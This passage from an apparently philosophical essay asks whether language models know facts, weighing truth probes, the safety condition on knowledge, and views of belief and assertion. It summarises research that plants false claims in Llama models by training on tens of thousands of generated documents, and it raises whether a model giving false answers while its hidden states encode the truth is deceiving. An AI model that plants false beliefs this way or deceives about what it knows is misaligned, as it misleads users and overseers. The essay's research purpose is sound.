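Uniformity means that one way of reading the hidden state works across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences. *The Confidence Manifold* found that probes trained on one set of questions often fail on another. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since it makes the representation useful to the people who interpret it.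 A model could track truth differently for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs, so a failure of uniformity is weaker evidence against belief than a failure of any of the other three requirements.

Use means that the model draws on the state as it would on a belief. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, and it picks the umbrella. A researcher then shifts its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper, the state was guiding its choice. If it still picks the umbrella however far the researcher shifts the state, the state fails the test. Applying this test is difficult because a model's outputs depend on more than its beliefs. A model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will produce different outputs from them.

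Ten correct readings out of ten leave use entirely untested.

### The label problem

Most truth probes learn from statements that researchers have labelled as true or false. The labels record what is true, which may differ from what the model believes. Suppose a model has true beliefs about 900 of 1,000 training statements and false beliefs about the other 100. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match 90% of the labels. A second probe that combined those beliefs with other cues in the hidden states might match 98%. Training on the labels favours the second probe, although it reads the model's beliefs less accurately.

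If the model believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the second probe might well give Canberra anyway. Largely because of how the probe is built, its readings would seldom be false under a nearby wording, so they would tend to satisfy the safety condition whatever the model believed.

Keeping the Australia question out of the training set weakens this effect, because the probe can't learn that answer. But researchers still count a false reading as the probe's mistake when they compare probes or choose a layer, so they select against probes that reflect the model's errors.

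Herrmann and Levinstein accept that their accuracy requirement starts from true beliefs. They compare it to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which requires assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. They expect researchers to later extend methods that work on true beliefs to false ones. They also discuss a criterion that Harding proposed in 2023 for linguistic properties such as grammatical number: a representation must be able to misrepresent. They consider it redundant, since anything that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value. They are right about representations, but a researcher can't tell from a probe's score on truth labels whether the probe has found one. Testing that requires false statements that the model, on independent evidence, accepts.

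### Planting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, created such statements in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose 24 false claims of four kinds and planted them, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
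| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbooks and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. This worked better than stating the claim in the model's instructions or using a technique that edits particular weights.

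The independent evidence is the behaviour of the models trained on documents. One planted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked models to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and judged whether the results fitted the claim. The models trained on documents used planted claims in tasks like these, and mostly kept to them through four rounds of argument with another model. Egregious claims were the main exception.

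Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary statements labelled as true or false. They then tested it on pairs of statements, one with the planted claim and one with the real fact, and counted a success only if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. It did so for most of the claims planted by documents, but not for the most egregious ones. The probe made these errors even though its training labels were correct and covered other subjects. The method is therefore not circular, at least for these claims, because a probe trained on truth labels can detect a false belief. If a probe indicates that a model takes Canberra to be Australia's capital, that is some evidence about the model, because the probe could have indicated Sydney.

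The probe also classified false claims as true when they were stated in the instructions, although models often dropped those claims when challenged. The probe may therefore respond to whatever the model is treating as true in the current conversation, which can fall well short of belief.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not planted, and looked for a single direction that separated true from false across all 60. They trained each probe on 59 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. The misses on later events are the least surprising, since nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted those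 claims and the model treated many of them as plausible even before the planting.

The model may not have disbelieved the falsehoods that these probes caught. The label problem is worse here, because the probe learns from planted falsehoods marked as false and will use any trace that sets them apart. One trace may have come from the documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues caution that a difference in representation need not mean disbelief. Their larger model defended many subtle falsehoods in debate, yet someone who looked only at the strict probe's results on claims like these might say that the model knew they were false.

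A model trained on egregiously false claims can behave inconsistently. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Recall and truth

The planted facts show that when a model acquires a false belief, a probe's reading can change to match it. Ordinary errors raise a related difficulty. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in the text that models learn from. This association helps a model say where he began his political career, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu.

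Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether probes can detect errors of this kind. They gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts to complete, and it got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as driven by an association with the subject if blocking changed the predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others.

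A probe on the last token's hidden state distinguished correct answers from errors not driven by associations with an AUC of 0.93. For errors driven by associations, the probe's AUC was only 0.69, and the probability of the answer did no better than chance, at 0.49. A Mistral model gave similar results. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and carry little information about whether what it recalls is true. The sorting method guarantees some of the resemblance between correct answers and association errors, but interventions on other parts of the computation also showed it. The experiments covered only short factual completions, and an AUC of 0.69 is consistent with a weak signal of truth.

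This result makes errors harder to detect, but it is what we would expect if the states carried beliefs. A person who wrongly believes that Obama was born in Chicago feels no different from someone who correctly believes he was born in Honolulu. The result also fits the possibility that the state encodes only an association between Obama and Chicago. Such a state would not distinguish being born in Chicago from working there, so it could not be a belief about either.

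The same doubt applies to the Canberra reading, because a probe that responds to how strongly a city is associated with Australia could give steady readings even if the model does not represent which city is the capital. The question about Australia's largest city is also a useful check, because Sydney and Canberra are both strongly associated with the country.

### Does the model use the state?

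Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether anything in each required action. Physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1%, while a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

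The subtraction mixes the share of hazards the model flagged at one threshold (45.1%) with an AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. With a high enough threshold, the probe too would flag only 45% of hazards. The probe was right on 96% of the 400 cases and the model on 70%, a gap in accuracy of 26 points. The grading also missed many of the model's warnings, because it searched the replies for fixed phrases such as "call your doctor". A refined version of the grading raised the share of hazards flagged to 72.9%.

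The probe's score may also overstate what the model knows. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised which source a text came from would be right 80% of the time, with an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's AUC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where the hidden states reflect little more than the words in the message. Much of what the probe detected could therefore be wording or style that has little to do with danger.

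Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by changing the model's internal states. The most successful method added the average difference between the states for hazards the model had caught and those it had missed. At its highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and made the model miss 5. Another method adjusted 20 internal features associated with hazards and changed no results. In a second model, adjusting concepts related to the hazard did no better than adjusting random ones.

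These failures are weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads. The direction that worked best was only moderately aligned with the one that separates hazards from harmless cases, and each method changed the state in a limited way. The counts also cover only hazards, so they don't show how many harmless messages the model would have flagged after the change.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, on 25 facts. They put a falsehood about each fact into prompts in five ways. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model went along with it for one to four.

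In 25 cases they examined, the model repeated the falsehood although the correct word was detectable in its hidden states. Erasing the direction associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of these cases, while erasing a random direction restored it in none. A probe they trained on 640 other prompts detected truth with 77% accuracy, but erasing its direction did not restore any correct answers either. They conclude that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can decode.

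The conclusion may be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it. Erasing a falsehood can let the model answer correctly, but erasing a direction that encodes the truth should, if anything, make correct answers rarer. A fairer test would shift the hidden state along the probe's direction towards "true", or check whether erasing that direction causes errors on questions the model normally answers correctly.

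### The part of a state that a model can put into words

Davide and Collovà found the direction for each word with a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic. For each layer, the researchers estimate how a small change in the hidden state h affects the model's final hidden state, at the same token or a later one, and average over a thousand texts:

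J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying the hidden state h by J and then by the model's final scoring weights gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A high score means that, across many contexts, the state tends to make the model say that word at some point. The J-space is the part of a state that a few of these words can account for.

Researchers asked Claude models to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping one item's J-space part for another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

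The same small part, the J-space, also carries steps in reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model answers 8 without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the J-space, the answer became 6.

A probe trained on a whole hidden state may rely mostly on the part outside the J-space, and its accuracy would not reveal this. If the Canberra probe did, it could decode the right city under every wording while the model's answers depended on something else.

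Information outside the J-space can still affect what a model does. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length, although a character count appeared in its J-space only when the researchers asked for it. A model can therefore use information for one task and not for another, so a researcher who tests only its answers to questions may wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the information.

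### Belief as a disposition

Some philosophers would say that hidden states are the wrong place to look for belief. On a dispositional account, believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia means being inclined to speak and act accordingly, for example by saying so when asked or by sending a letter for parliament there. A state that never guides speech or action is therefore not a belief, however accurately a probe reads it. A tree's rings record its age, but the tree does nothing differently because of them, so on this account they are not a belief.

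Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree with this view. Their use requirement is that beliefs guide action, and they accept that many accounts of belief don't need internal representations. They look inside models because they think a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal its beliefs, since it only produces text and does no long-term planning. That reason has weakened as models have begun to carry out tasks with tools, which makes richer evidence possible, such as the smart-oven test.

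The dispositional reply is strongest against a state that never guides anything, but it is hard to show that a state never does. Minerva repeated a falsehood in one kind of prompt and gave the correct answer in another, so it was disposed to state the truth when asked for it. The line-length count looked absent until the researchers asked about it. Each study shows at most that a model failed to use some information in one task. A person who keeps a secret for years likewise holds a belief without acting on it in most conversations.

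Dispositions can also conflict. The model trained on the inverse cube law was disposed both to calculate with it and to reject it. The model in the Canberra example is disposed to name Canberra under six wordings and Sydney under four. A dispositional account may give no definite answer to whether such a model believes that Canberra is the capital, even if a probe reads Canberra every time.

To narrow this down, a researcher could take the six wordings under which the model answers Canberra, replace the state the probe reads with the one that corresponds to Sydney, and check whether the answers change, along with other behaviour such as where the model addresses a letter to parliament. If they change, the state guides the model under those wordings, and something overrides it under the other four. If nothing changes, the correct answers come from somewhere else, and the probe's ten correct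 readings are no evidence of what the model believes.

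## What the safety condition should apply to

In the Canberra example, the model names the right capital under six of ten wordings, while a fixed probe reads the right capital under all ten. Suppose the probe has passed its checks and swapping the state it reads changes what the model does, so there is some reason to call that state a belief. Whether the model knows that Canberra is the capital still depends on what the safety condition applies to. On the state view, it applies to the state the probe reads. On the assertion view, it applies to the answer the model gives. On the elicitation view, the model knows when asked in some ways and not in others. On the split view, we judge the state and the answer separately and give no single verdict.

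### The state view

The case for the state view starts from the wording of the condition, which concerns beliefs in all three versions. If the model's belief that the capital is Canberra holds under all ten wordings, its four answers of "Sydney" are false statements but not false beliefs, so they don't violate the condition.

We often separate what people know from how well they perform when questioned. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who insists that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, he correctly gives the year Elizabeth I died, though he thinks he is guessing, and gets several other dates right. He once learned these dates but has forgotten doing so. Radford thought the man knew when Elizabeth died, because what he had learned still guided his answers even though he had no confidence in them.

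This supports the state view less neatly than it seems to. Radford used the case to argue that a person can know something without believing it, since the man wasn't sure of the date and would have denied knowing it. If Radford is right, the man has no belief for the safety condition to apply to, and a defender of the state view must apply it to whatever he retained from his lessons. Other philosophers reply that the man did believe the date without realising it. He also answered correctly but hesitantly, whereas the model answers "Sydney" with no sign of doubt.

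Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, borrow a closer case from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this answer that they don't know whose ark it was.

This defence can excuse any wrong answer as a slip, so no answer could show that the model doesn't know. A person who slips usually corrects the word when someone repeats it back, but models don't reliably do this. In the Volvo example, where the probe ranked the right answers first, Gemma-2-9B gave its own wrong answer, "BMW", a 94% chance of being correct. A person who stands by a wrong answer when invited to reconsider has not made a slip, even if a brain scan suggests that they know the right one.

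A defender of the state view can count an error as a slip if a correction that carries no information about the particular question removes it. Most of Qwen3-0.6B's errors in the logic test count as slips, because moving its threshold to the median margin removed them. The median doesn't indicate whether any given conclusion follows, so the information that sorted the conclusions was already in the model's scores. Errors like these are compatible with knowing. The Volvo error doesn't count as a slip, because a shift that affects all the answers equally can't put the right one first, and the probe is the only evidence that the model knows that answer.

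### The assertion view

Most people who use a language model never see its hidden states, only its answer to the wording they typed. If another natural wording would have drawn a false answer, they were lucky to get a true one. The safety condition is meant to exclude this kind of luck, so on the assertion view, a model knows something only if it could not easily have asserted a false answer to the question.

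Williamson also ties assertion to knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives his rule as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". The evidence comes from conversation. If a woman asserts that the shop is shut, we may ask "How do you know?", even though she never mentioned knowing. She can't reply that she never claimed to know. If she falls back on "I think it's shut", she has replaced her assertion with a weaker one. By this standard, a user may take the model's unhedged "Sydney" as a claim to know.

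The rule gives the assertion view only limited support, because it settles which assertions are proper given what the speaker knows but doesn't change what knowledge is. Someone who safely believes that Canberra is Australia's capital but says "Sydney" breaks the rule and still knows the capital.

Jennifer Lackey's work gives the view better support, because she applies the requirements to the speaker's words instead of her beliefs. In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) rejects Williamson's rule and proposes that a speaker may assert what it is reasonable for her to believe. Her best-known example, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is a schoolteacher named Stella. Stella is a creationist who bases her belief on faith and admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports,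 so after consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe this on her word and seem to know it, although she doesn't believe it herself.

Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, reports Lackey's general conclusion that people can learn facts from speakers who don't believe them, as long as the testimony is itself "reliable, safe and sensitive". Testimony is sensitive, roughly, if the speaker would not have given it had it been false. Lackey thus applies safety to statements.

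Robert Audi doubts that Stella's testimony is safe. She would teach whatever the school required, true or false, so pupils who rely on her word alone don't know. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they do know, but not on her word alone. Carter and Nickel answer the first point by changing the example so that Stella teaches an optional physics course, chooses the material herself, and reports the discovery of a particle that conflicts with her religion. They reply to the second point, as Peter Graham does, that almost nothing pupils learn in class would then count as knowledge from testimony alone, since pupils generally assume that their teachers teach truths.

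Audi's worry may be unfair to Stella, but it fits the Canberra model well. The model's answer depends on the wording much as Stella's lesson depends on the school, so a user who is told "Canberra" gets a true answer from a source that could easily have given a false one.

The example is also awkward for anyone who wants to use it to decide what a model knows, because the pupils gain knowledge while Stella, who lacks the belief, does not. Carter and Nickel point out that a scientific instrument that reports its readings in words can give its users knowledge, and nobody has to insist that the instrument knows anything. Graham thinks even wind in the trees could give people knowledge, if it sounded like a sentence and would not have sounded that way unless the sentence were true. If safe words were enough for knowledge, a well-made talking thermometer would know the temperature.

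A defender might reply that "Does the model know?" is short for "Can I learn this from it?" According to *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017), a speaker who sets out to inform need not believe what she asserts, and it need not even be reasonable for her to believe it. The norm of assertion concerns what she helps her audience to believe. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, takes a similar view of language models, holding that they have no beliefs but that their outputs function as knowledge claims and can be more or less justified. On this reply, the Canberra model does not know the answer if the person asking can't learn it from the model, and someone who asks once and has no other evidence can't.

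Some philosophers think that even a reliable answer would not be enough. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, describe the natural view that we learn from speakers because they have knowledge to pass on. On this view, users can't gain knowledge from a model that has none. Paul Faulkner weakens the requirement so that only someone earlier in the chain has to know, such as the biologists behind Stella's library books. A model's answers about Australia also come from text written by people who knew its capital. Carter and Nickel designed the physics example to defeat this version too. The physicist who observed the particle and the two referees who repeated the experiment share Stella's religion, so nobody who saw the evidence believes in the particle. Whether or not that example succeeds, knowledgeable authors at the start of the chain don't make the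 model's answer safe, because the same chain sometimes produces the answer "Sydney".

### The elicitation view

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he replies at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he struggles and can't say. Jack has the information in both cases, but he can use it to answer only the first question.

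Elga and Rayo argue that an ordinary report of what Jack believes can't capture this. We should expect him to answer both questions if he believes the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, and neither if he doesn't. They therefore describe his mind with an access table. Each row gives an elicitation condition, such as being asked for a name given an apartment number, and the information available to him under that condition.

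Their other examples are closer to the Canberra model. A witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. Calling her uncertain would be wrong, because she never hesitates. Calling her confused is true but leaves out too much, because a second witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one is just as confused. An answer stability score has the same defect. Two models that name Canberra under six of ten wordings both score 0.6, even if they are right on different wordings.

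On the elicitation view, we should say that such a model knows the capital when asked in one way but not when asked in another, which requires no claim about its hidden states. Elga and Rayo compare their tables to the outlook of a book buyer who cares only that a book arrives quickly, not whether it came from a warehouse or was printed on demand. A probe's reading is not a row in the table, because the model isn't choosing or answering when a researcher fits a classifier to its states. On this view, ten correct readings therefore don't count toward what the model knows until they are reflected in something it does.

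An obvious objection is that it is unclear how finely to divide the conditions. If every wording has its own row, the table is just a list of the model's outputs and explains nothing. Safety also becomes empty, as it does when every wording counts as its own basis. Elga and Rayo accept that the conditions need to be coarse enough to describe the model's behaviour systematically while still accounting for as much of it as possible, but they offer no rule for balancing these two aims.

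Some models' reliability varies between types of prompt broad enough to be useful. Minerva-7B, for example, usually went along with a falsehood that the prompt presupposed, but rarely did so when the prompt asked for the truth. Each of these conditions covers many possible wordings, so safety can be tested within it. Suppose a model names Canberra in 19 of 20 direct questions and in 5 of 20 requests to agree or disagree. It would come close to passing Pritchard's version of safety on the direct questions and would clearly fail on the requests. If the wordings that produce "Canberra" have nothing in common that would help predict the answer to a new one, there is no condition to which the knowledge could be relative, and the model is unreliable.

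The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds the idea of a fragmented mind promising but calls it a crude simplification. He gives the example of a chess player who overlooks that his move allows an easy checkmate. The player has all the information he needs but fails to access it. In Rayo and Elga's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, the fragments are not permanent, because a rational agent will often bring them together through trains of thought. Something similar may happen when a model reasons before it answers. Reasoning helped the models that Calderon and colleagues tested recall facts they had missed. A verdict relative to the wording may therefore hold only for answers given without reasoning.

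### The split view

Stella reliably makes a true statement that she does not believe. The Canberra model is nearly the opposite case, because if its state is a belief, it reliably believes the truth but does not reliably state it. A single verdict on either case would leave out the belief or the statement. On the split view, the model's state is safe and its assertion is unsafe, and these are two separate facts about it.

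A patient known as D.F., whom Elga and Rayo also discuss, shows that people can need this kind of description too. Damage to her visual abilities left her unable to report the angle of a slot or to turn a card to match it. When asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached out. An accurate description is that she can use the information to post a card but not to report the angle. Saying outright that she knows the angle, or that she doesn't, would be misleading.

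One might object that the split view only restates in philosophical language two facts the reader already had, an internal stability of 1.0 and an answer stability of 0.6. Neither half of the view implies that the model knows. A safe state counts as knowledge only if it is a belief and meets whatever else knowledge requires, and Stella's example shows that a safe assertion can come from a speaker who doesn't know.

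But which half matters depends on the use. Someone acting on the model's answer needs the assertion to be safe, while someone reading its states with a probe needs the state to be safe. Anyone who wants a single word can say "knows" only when both are safe, and otherwise say which one isn't. This is stricter than ordinary usage, which would often credit Radford's man with knowing the date, but it won't lead anyone to rely on an answer that the next user might not get.

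### Where the basis ends

The dispute between the state view and the assertion view depends heavily on what belongs to the basis. Suppose a nurse reads 38.5 on a thermometer and writes it on a chart so hurriedly that her 5 could easily pass for a 6. She knows the temperature, because the basis of her belief is the thermometer and doesn't include her handwriting. When a doctor then reads the chart, the basis of his belief includes the thermometer, the nurse and the handwriting. Even if he reads the chart correctly, he could easily have read 38.6.

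On the state view, the layers that turn a belief into the word "Canberra" or "Sydney" are like the nurse's handwriting, so their errors don't affect what the model knows. On the assertion view, those errors matter as much as any others, as they do to the doctor.

Comparing a model's belief with its answer works only if the model has finished forming the belief before it starts to write, and nothing in a model clearly marks that point. If the hidden states favour Canberra as Australia's capital at one layer and Sydney at a later one, the model may have had a belief that never reached the output, or the later layers may have revised an early estimate.

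The apple example shows why we can't choose what the safety condition applies to just to suit the result. Under the original phrasing, a late hidden state favoured the right count but the model answered wrongly. When asked to tally, the model answered correctly although a late hidden state favoured eight. Most people would say that the last layers corrected a mistake in the second case, not that the model believed there were eight apples and misspoke. If so, the last layers belong to the basis, and under the original phrasing they introduced a mistake. The state view is more plausible when a probe still reads the right answer from the last hidden state, because only the final scoring step comes after it.

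When a belief forms also matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of safety makes the close cases depend on the person, the proposition, the method and the time the belief is formed. If a model forms its belief about Canberra when it reads a prompt, each rewording is a new occasion on which it could go wrong, so trying ten wordings is a reasonable test of safety. Hidden states exist only while a model is processing text, which favours this description. But the information about Australia comes from the weights, which are set in training and do not change between prompts. If the belief dates from training, rewording tests only whether the model can bring it out. A model that picked up a fact from one careless web page might then give a steady reading and still have an unsafe belief, because the page could easily have been wrong.

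The probe may also belong to the basis. If it has learned to refine a faint signal, as Sun and colleagues suspected of their arithmetic probes, then the model and the probe together produce the reading "Canberra" ten times out of ten. Elga and Rayo give the example of reverse phone books, which list people by number instead of by name and which hackers prized in the early 1980s. A reverse phone book holds the same listings as an ordinary one, but only the reverse book lets a hacker find at once who has a given number. A probe that makes information in the hidden state easier to use is somewhat like a reverse phone book. It helps the researcher, and we can explain that help without saying that the phone book knows anything.

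If the model and the probe together form the basis, testing one fixed probe is not enough. The researcher could easily have drawn different training examples and ended up with a different probe, so the nearby cases include those probes too. Suppose she trains twenty probes on different samples. Sixteen read Canberra under all ten wordings, and four read Sydney. If she kept one of the sixteen, internal stability is 1.0, yet she could easily have kept a probe that was wrong. But if the probe is only an instrument for observing the model's belief, the four that read Sydney are faulty instruments and don't bear on what the model knows.

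The split view seems the most defensible of the four because how the computation works doesn't by itself settle where the basis ends, and philosophers have no agreed rule for drawing the line. Reporting the state and the assertion separately gives the result for two natural choices of basis without treating either as the only correct one. The elicitation view is also useful when the errors follow a pattern, since it identifies which assertions are unsafe.

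### One successful rewording or nearly all of them

People who agree on what has to be right may still disagree about how often it has to be right. Kim and colleagues count a model as having accessible knowledge of an answer if at least one equivalent prompt brings it out without hints or further training. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, using up to 30 paraphrases of each question and varying the instructions and the settings for choosing the next token.

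Kim and colleagues then sorted the questions that the models got wrong in the original wording. With ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer, the models answered 62% of these correctly under at least one variant. The paper calls those errors semantic illusions. Another 36% were confabulations, which stayed wrong under every variant, with no expression of doubt. In the last 2%, the model was never right but sometimes expressed uncertainty. When an added instruction invited the model to say that it didn't know, confabulations fell to 4% and this last group rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed.

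The intuition behind counting one success is sound. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people can't answer at once, but on hearing "dreamt" they may feel that they already knew it. Similarly, if a model answers correctly after a prompt that doesn't hint at the answer, that suggests it had the information. Kim and colleagues found that, on average, their paraphrases made the correct answer no more predictable than the original questions did.

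Safety sets a far higher standard. The Canberra model passes easily if one success is enough, but fails if nearly every wording has to work. For the median semantic illusion question, Gemma answered correctly under five of the 30 paraphrases (about 17%) and Llama under four (about 13%). If safety applied to the answers, these successes would be considered lucky, even though they count as accessible knowledge.

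Kim and colleagues point out that testing extra variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a correct answer to one variant still counts whatever the model answers to the others. Under their standard, further testing can therefore only increase the knowledge they find, whereas under a safety condition that tolerates no error it can only reduce it.

Guessing matters much more when one success is enough to count as knowing. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right each time will be right at least once in ten tries 40% of the time, and at least once in 30 tries 79% of the time. On yes-no questions, a model that says yes to some wordings and no to others would count as knowing every answer. Kim and colleagues avoided this extreme case by using open-ended questions.

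One success is also too weak a test. If a single prompt that draws "Canberra" proves that the model has the right answer, a single prompt that draws "Sydney" should prove that it has the wrong one. Elga and Rayo decline to accept the matching rule for belief, on which someone believes whatever they can access under some condition. They would instead ascribe a belief when the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people normally associate with it. They note that David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge, on which a person knows something if any one compartment of the mind knows it. That rule is less exposed to the problem, because only true answers can be known.

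Kim and colleagues use "knowledge" loosely and say that their labels are diagnostic. The low standard works reasonably well for that purpose. Seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations, although they had only the original question as input. Some of this gap comes from the sorting, because a model that gets a question right one time in six will sometimes get it right on any second attempt.

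Research on language models has often used the lenient standard. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) trace it in *Defining Knowledge* to a 2019 protocol that credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". They note that the same model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the sentence is reworded. They surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to see which of five definitions of knowledge from philosophy they would accept.

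| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic notion that can't be analysed further | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

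When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The share saying that models could know things in theory was higher, at 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 30% favoured using the same definition of knowledge for humans and non-humans, and 33% preferred different ones.

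These results are weak evidence about the safety condition, because none of the five definitions includes it. The definition credited to Williamson is the one that most philosophers rejected. For a model, it requires only that a statement be in the model's "knowledge bank", which has little to do with his views on error in similar cases. The definition that both groups liked best is closer to safety, because it also denies knowledge to someone who is right by accident. It concerns how a belief arises, which fits the state view better than the assertion view, but the respondents weren't choosing between those views.

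Fierro and colleagues also show that whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Llama-3-8B said that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Under the paper's strict version of true belief, which rules out contradictions, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. Under justified true belief it does, because it could correctly explain why they are.

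### Verdicts on the four outcomes

We can now give a verdict on each of the four combinations of answer and probe reading in the earlier table, assuming that the probe has passed its checks and that the state it reads can reasonably be considered a belief.

| Answer | Reading | State view | Assertion view | Elicitation view | Split view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Knows | Knows | Knows under every condition tested | Safe state, safe assertion |
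| Unstable | Stable | Knows | Doesn't know | Knows under some conditions, if the errors follow a pattern | Safe state, unsafe assertion |
| Stable | Unstable | Undecided until a better probe is available | Knows, unless the answer is a habit | Knows under every condition tested, unless the answer is a habit | Safe assertion, state in doubt |
| Unstable | Unstable | Doesn't know, unless the probe is poor | Doesn't know | Knows at most under some conditions | Neither is safe |

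When the hidden states and the answers are both stable, no nearby wording produces a false probe reading or a false answer, so the four views agree. All four could still be wrong if the model and the probe rely on the same shortcut, such as naming Canberra whenever a question mentions Australia. The model would then fail Pritchard's wider form of safety, because the same method gives a false answer when the question is about Australia's largest city.

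The views disagree most about the Canberra case, where the reading is stable but the answer is not. On the state view, the basis ends at the state, and the four wrong answers are slips. On the assertion view, the basis also includes the words, and four wordings in ten get a false answer. The elicitation view gives a useful verdict only if something distinguishes the six successful wordings from the other four. On the split view, we take both the reading and the answer at face value, and neither overrules the other.

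In the Wellington case, the model's answer is stable but the probe's reading is not. The probe has probably missed something, so a defender of the state view should wait for a better one. On both the assertion view and the elicitation view, the model knows because its answers are reliable, much as Stella's are. That reason does not extend to a habit like Qwen3-0.6B's constant "yes", which is stable but not safe in the wider sense, because the same method also produces false answers.

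When the hidden state and the answers are both unstable, false readings and false answers both occur in nearby cases. The model lacks knowledge on the state view because of the false readings, and on the assertion view because of the false answers. On the split view, neither the state nor the assertion is safe. The apple example belongs here if the crude reading before layer 26 is treated as a probe reading. The two phrasings that drew the right answer have no obvious feature in common, so there is little reason on the elicitation view to say the model knows the count. By the standard of accessible knowledge, one of those phrasings would have been enough. If a trained probe read 10 under all five phrasings, the example would move to the same row as Canberra.

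## What a divergence shows about honesty

The Canberra model may not be lying when it answers "Sydney" while a probe still decodes "Canberra" from its hidden states. Even if it knows the right answer, the false one can have an innocent cause, such as a badly placed threshold. None of the four positions on safety settles whether it is lying, because they concern what the model knows.

### Honesty and lying

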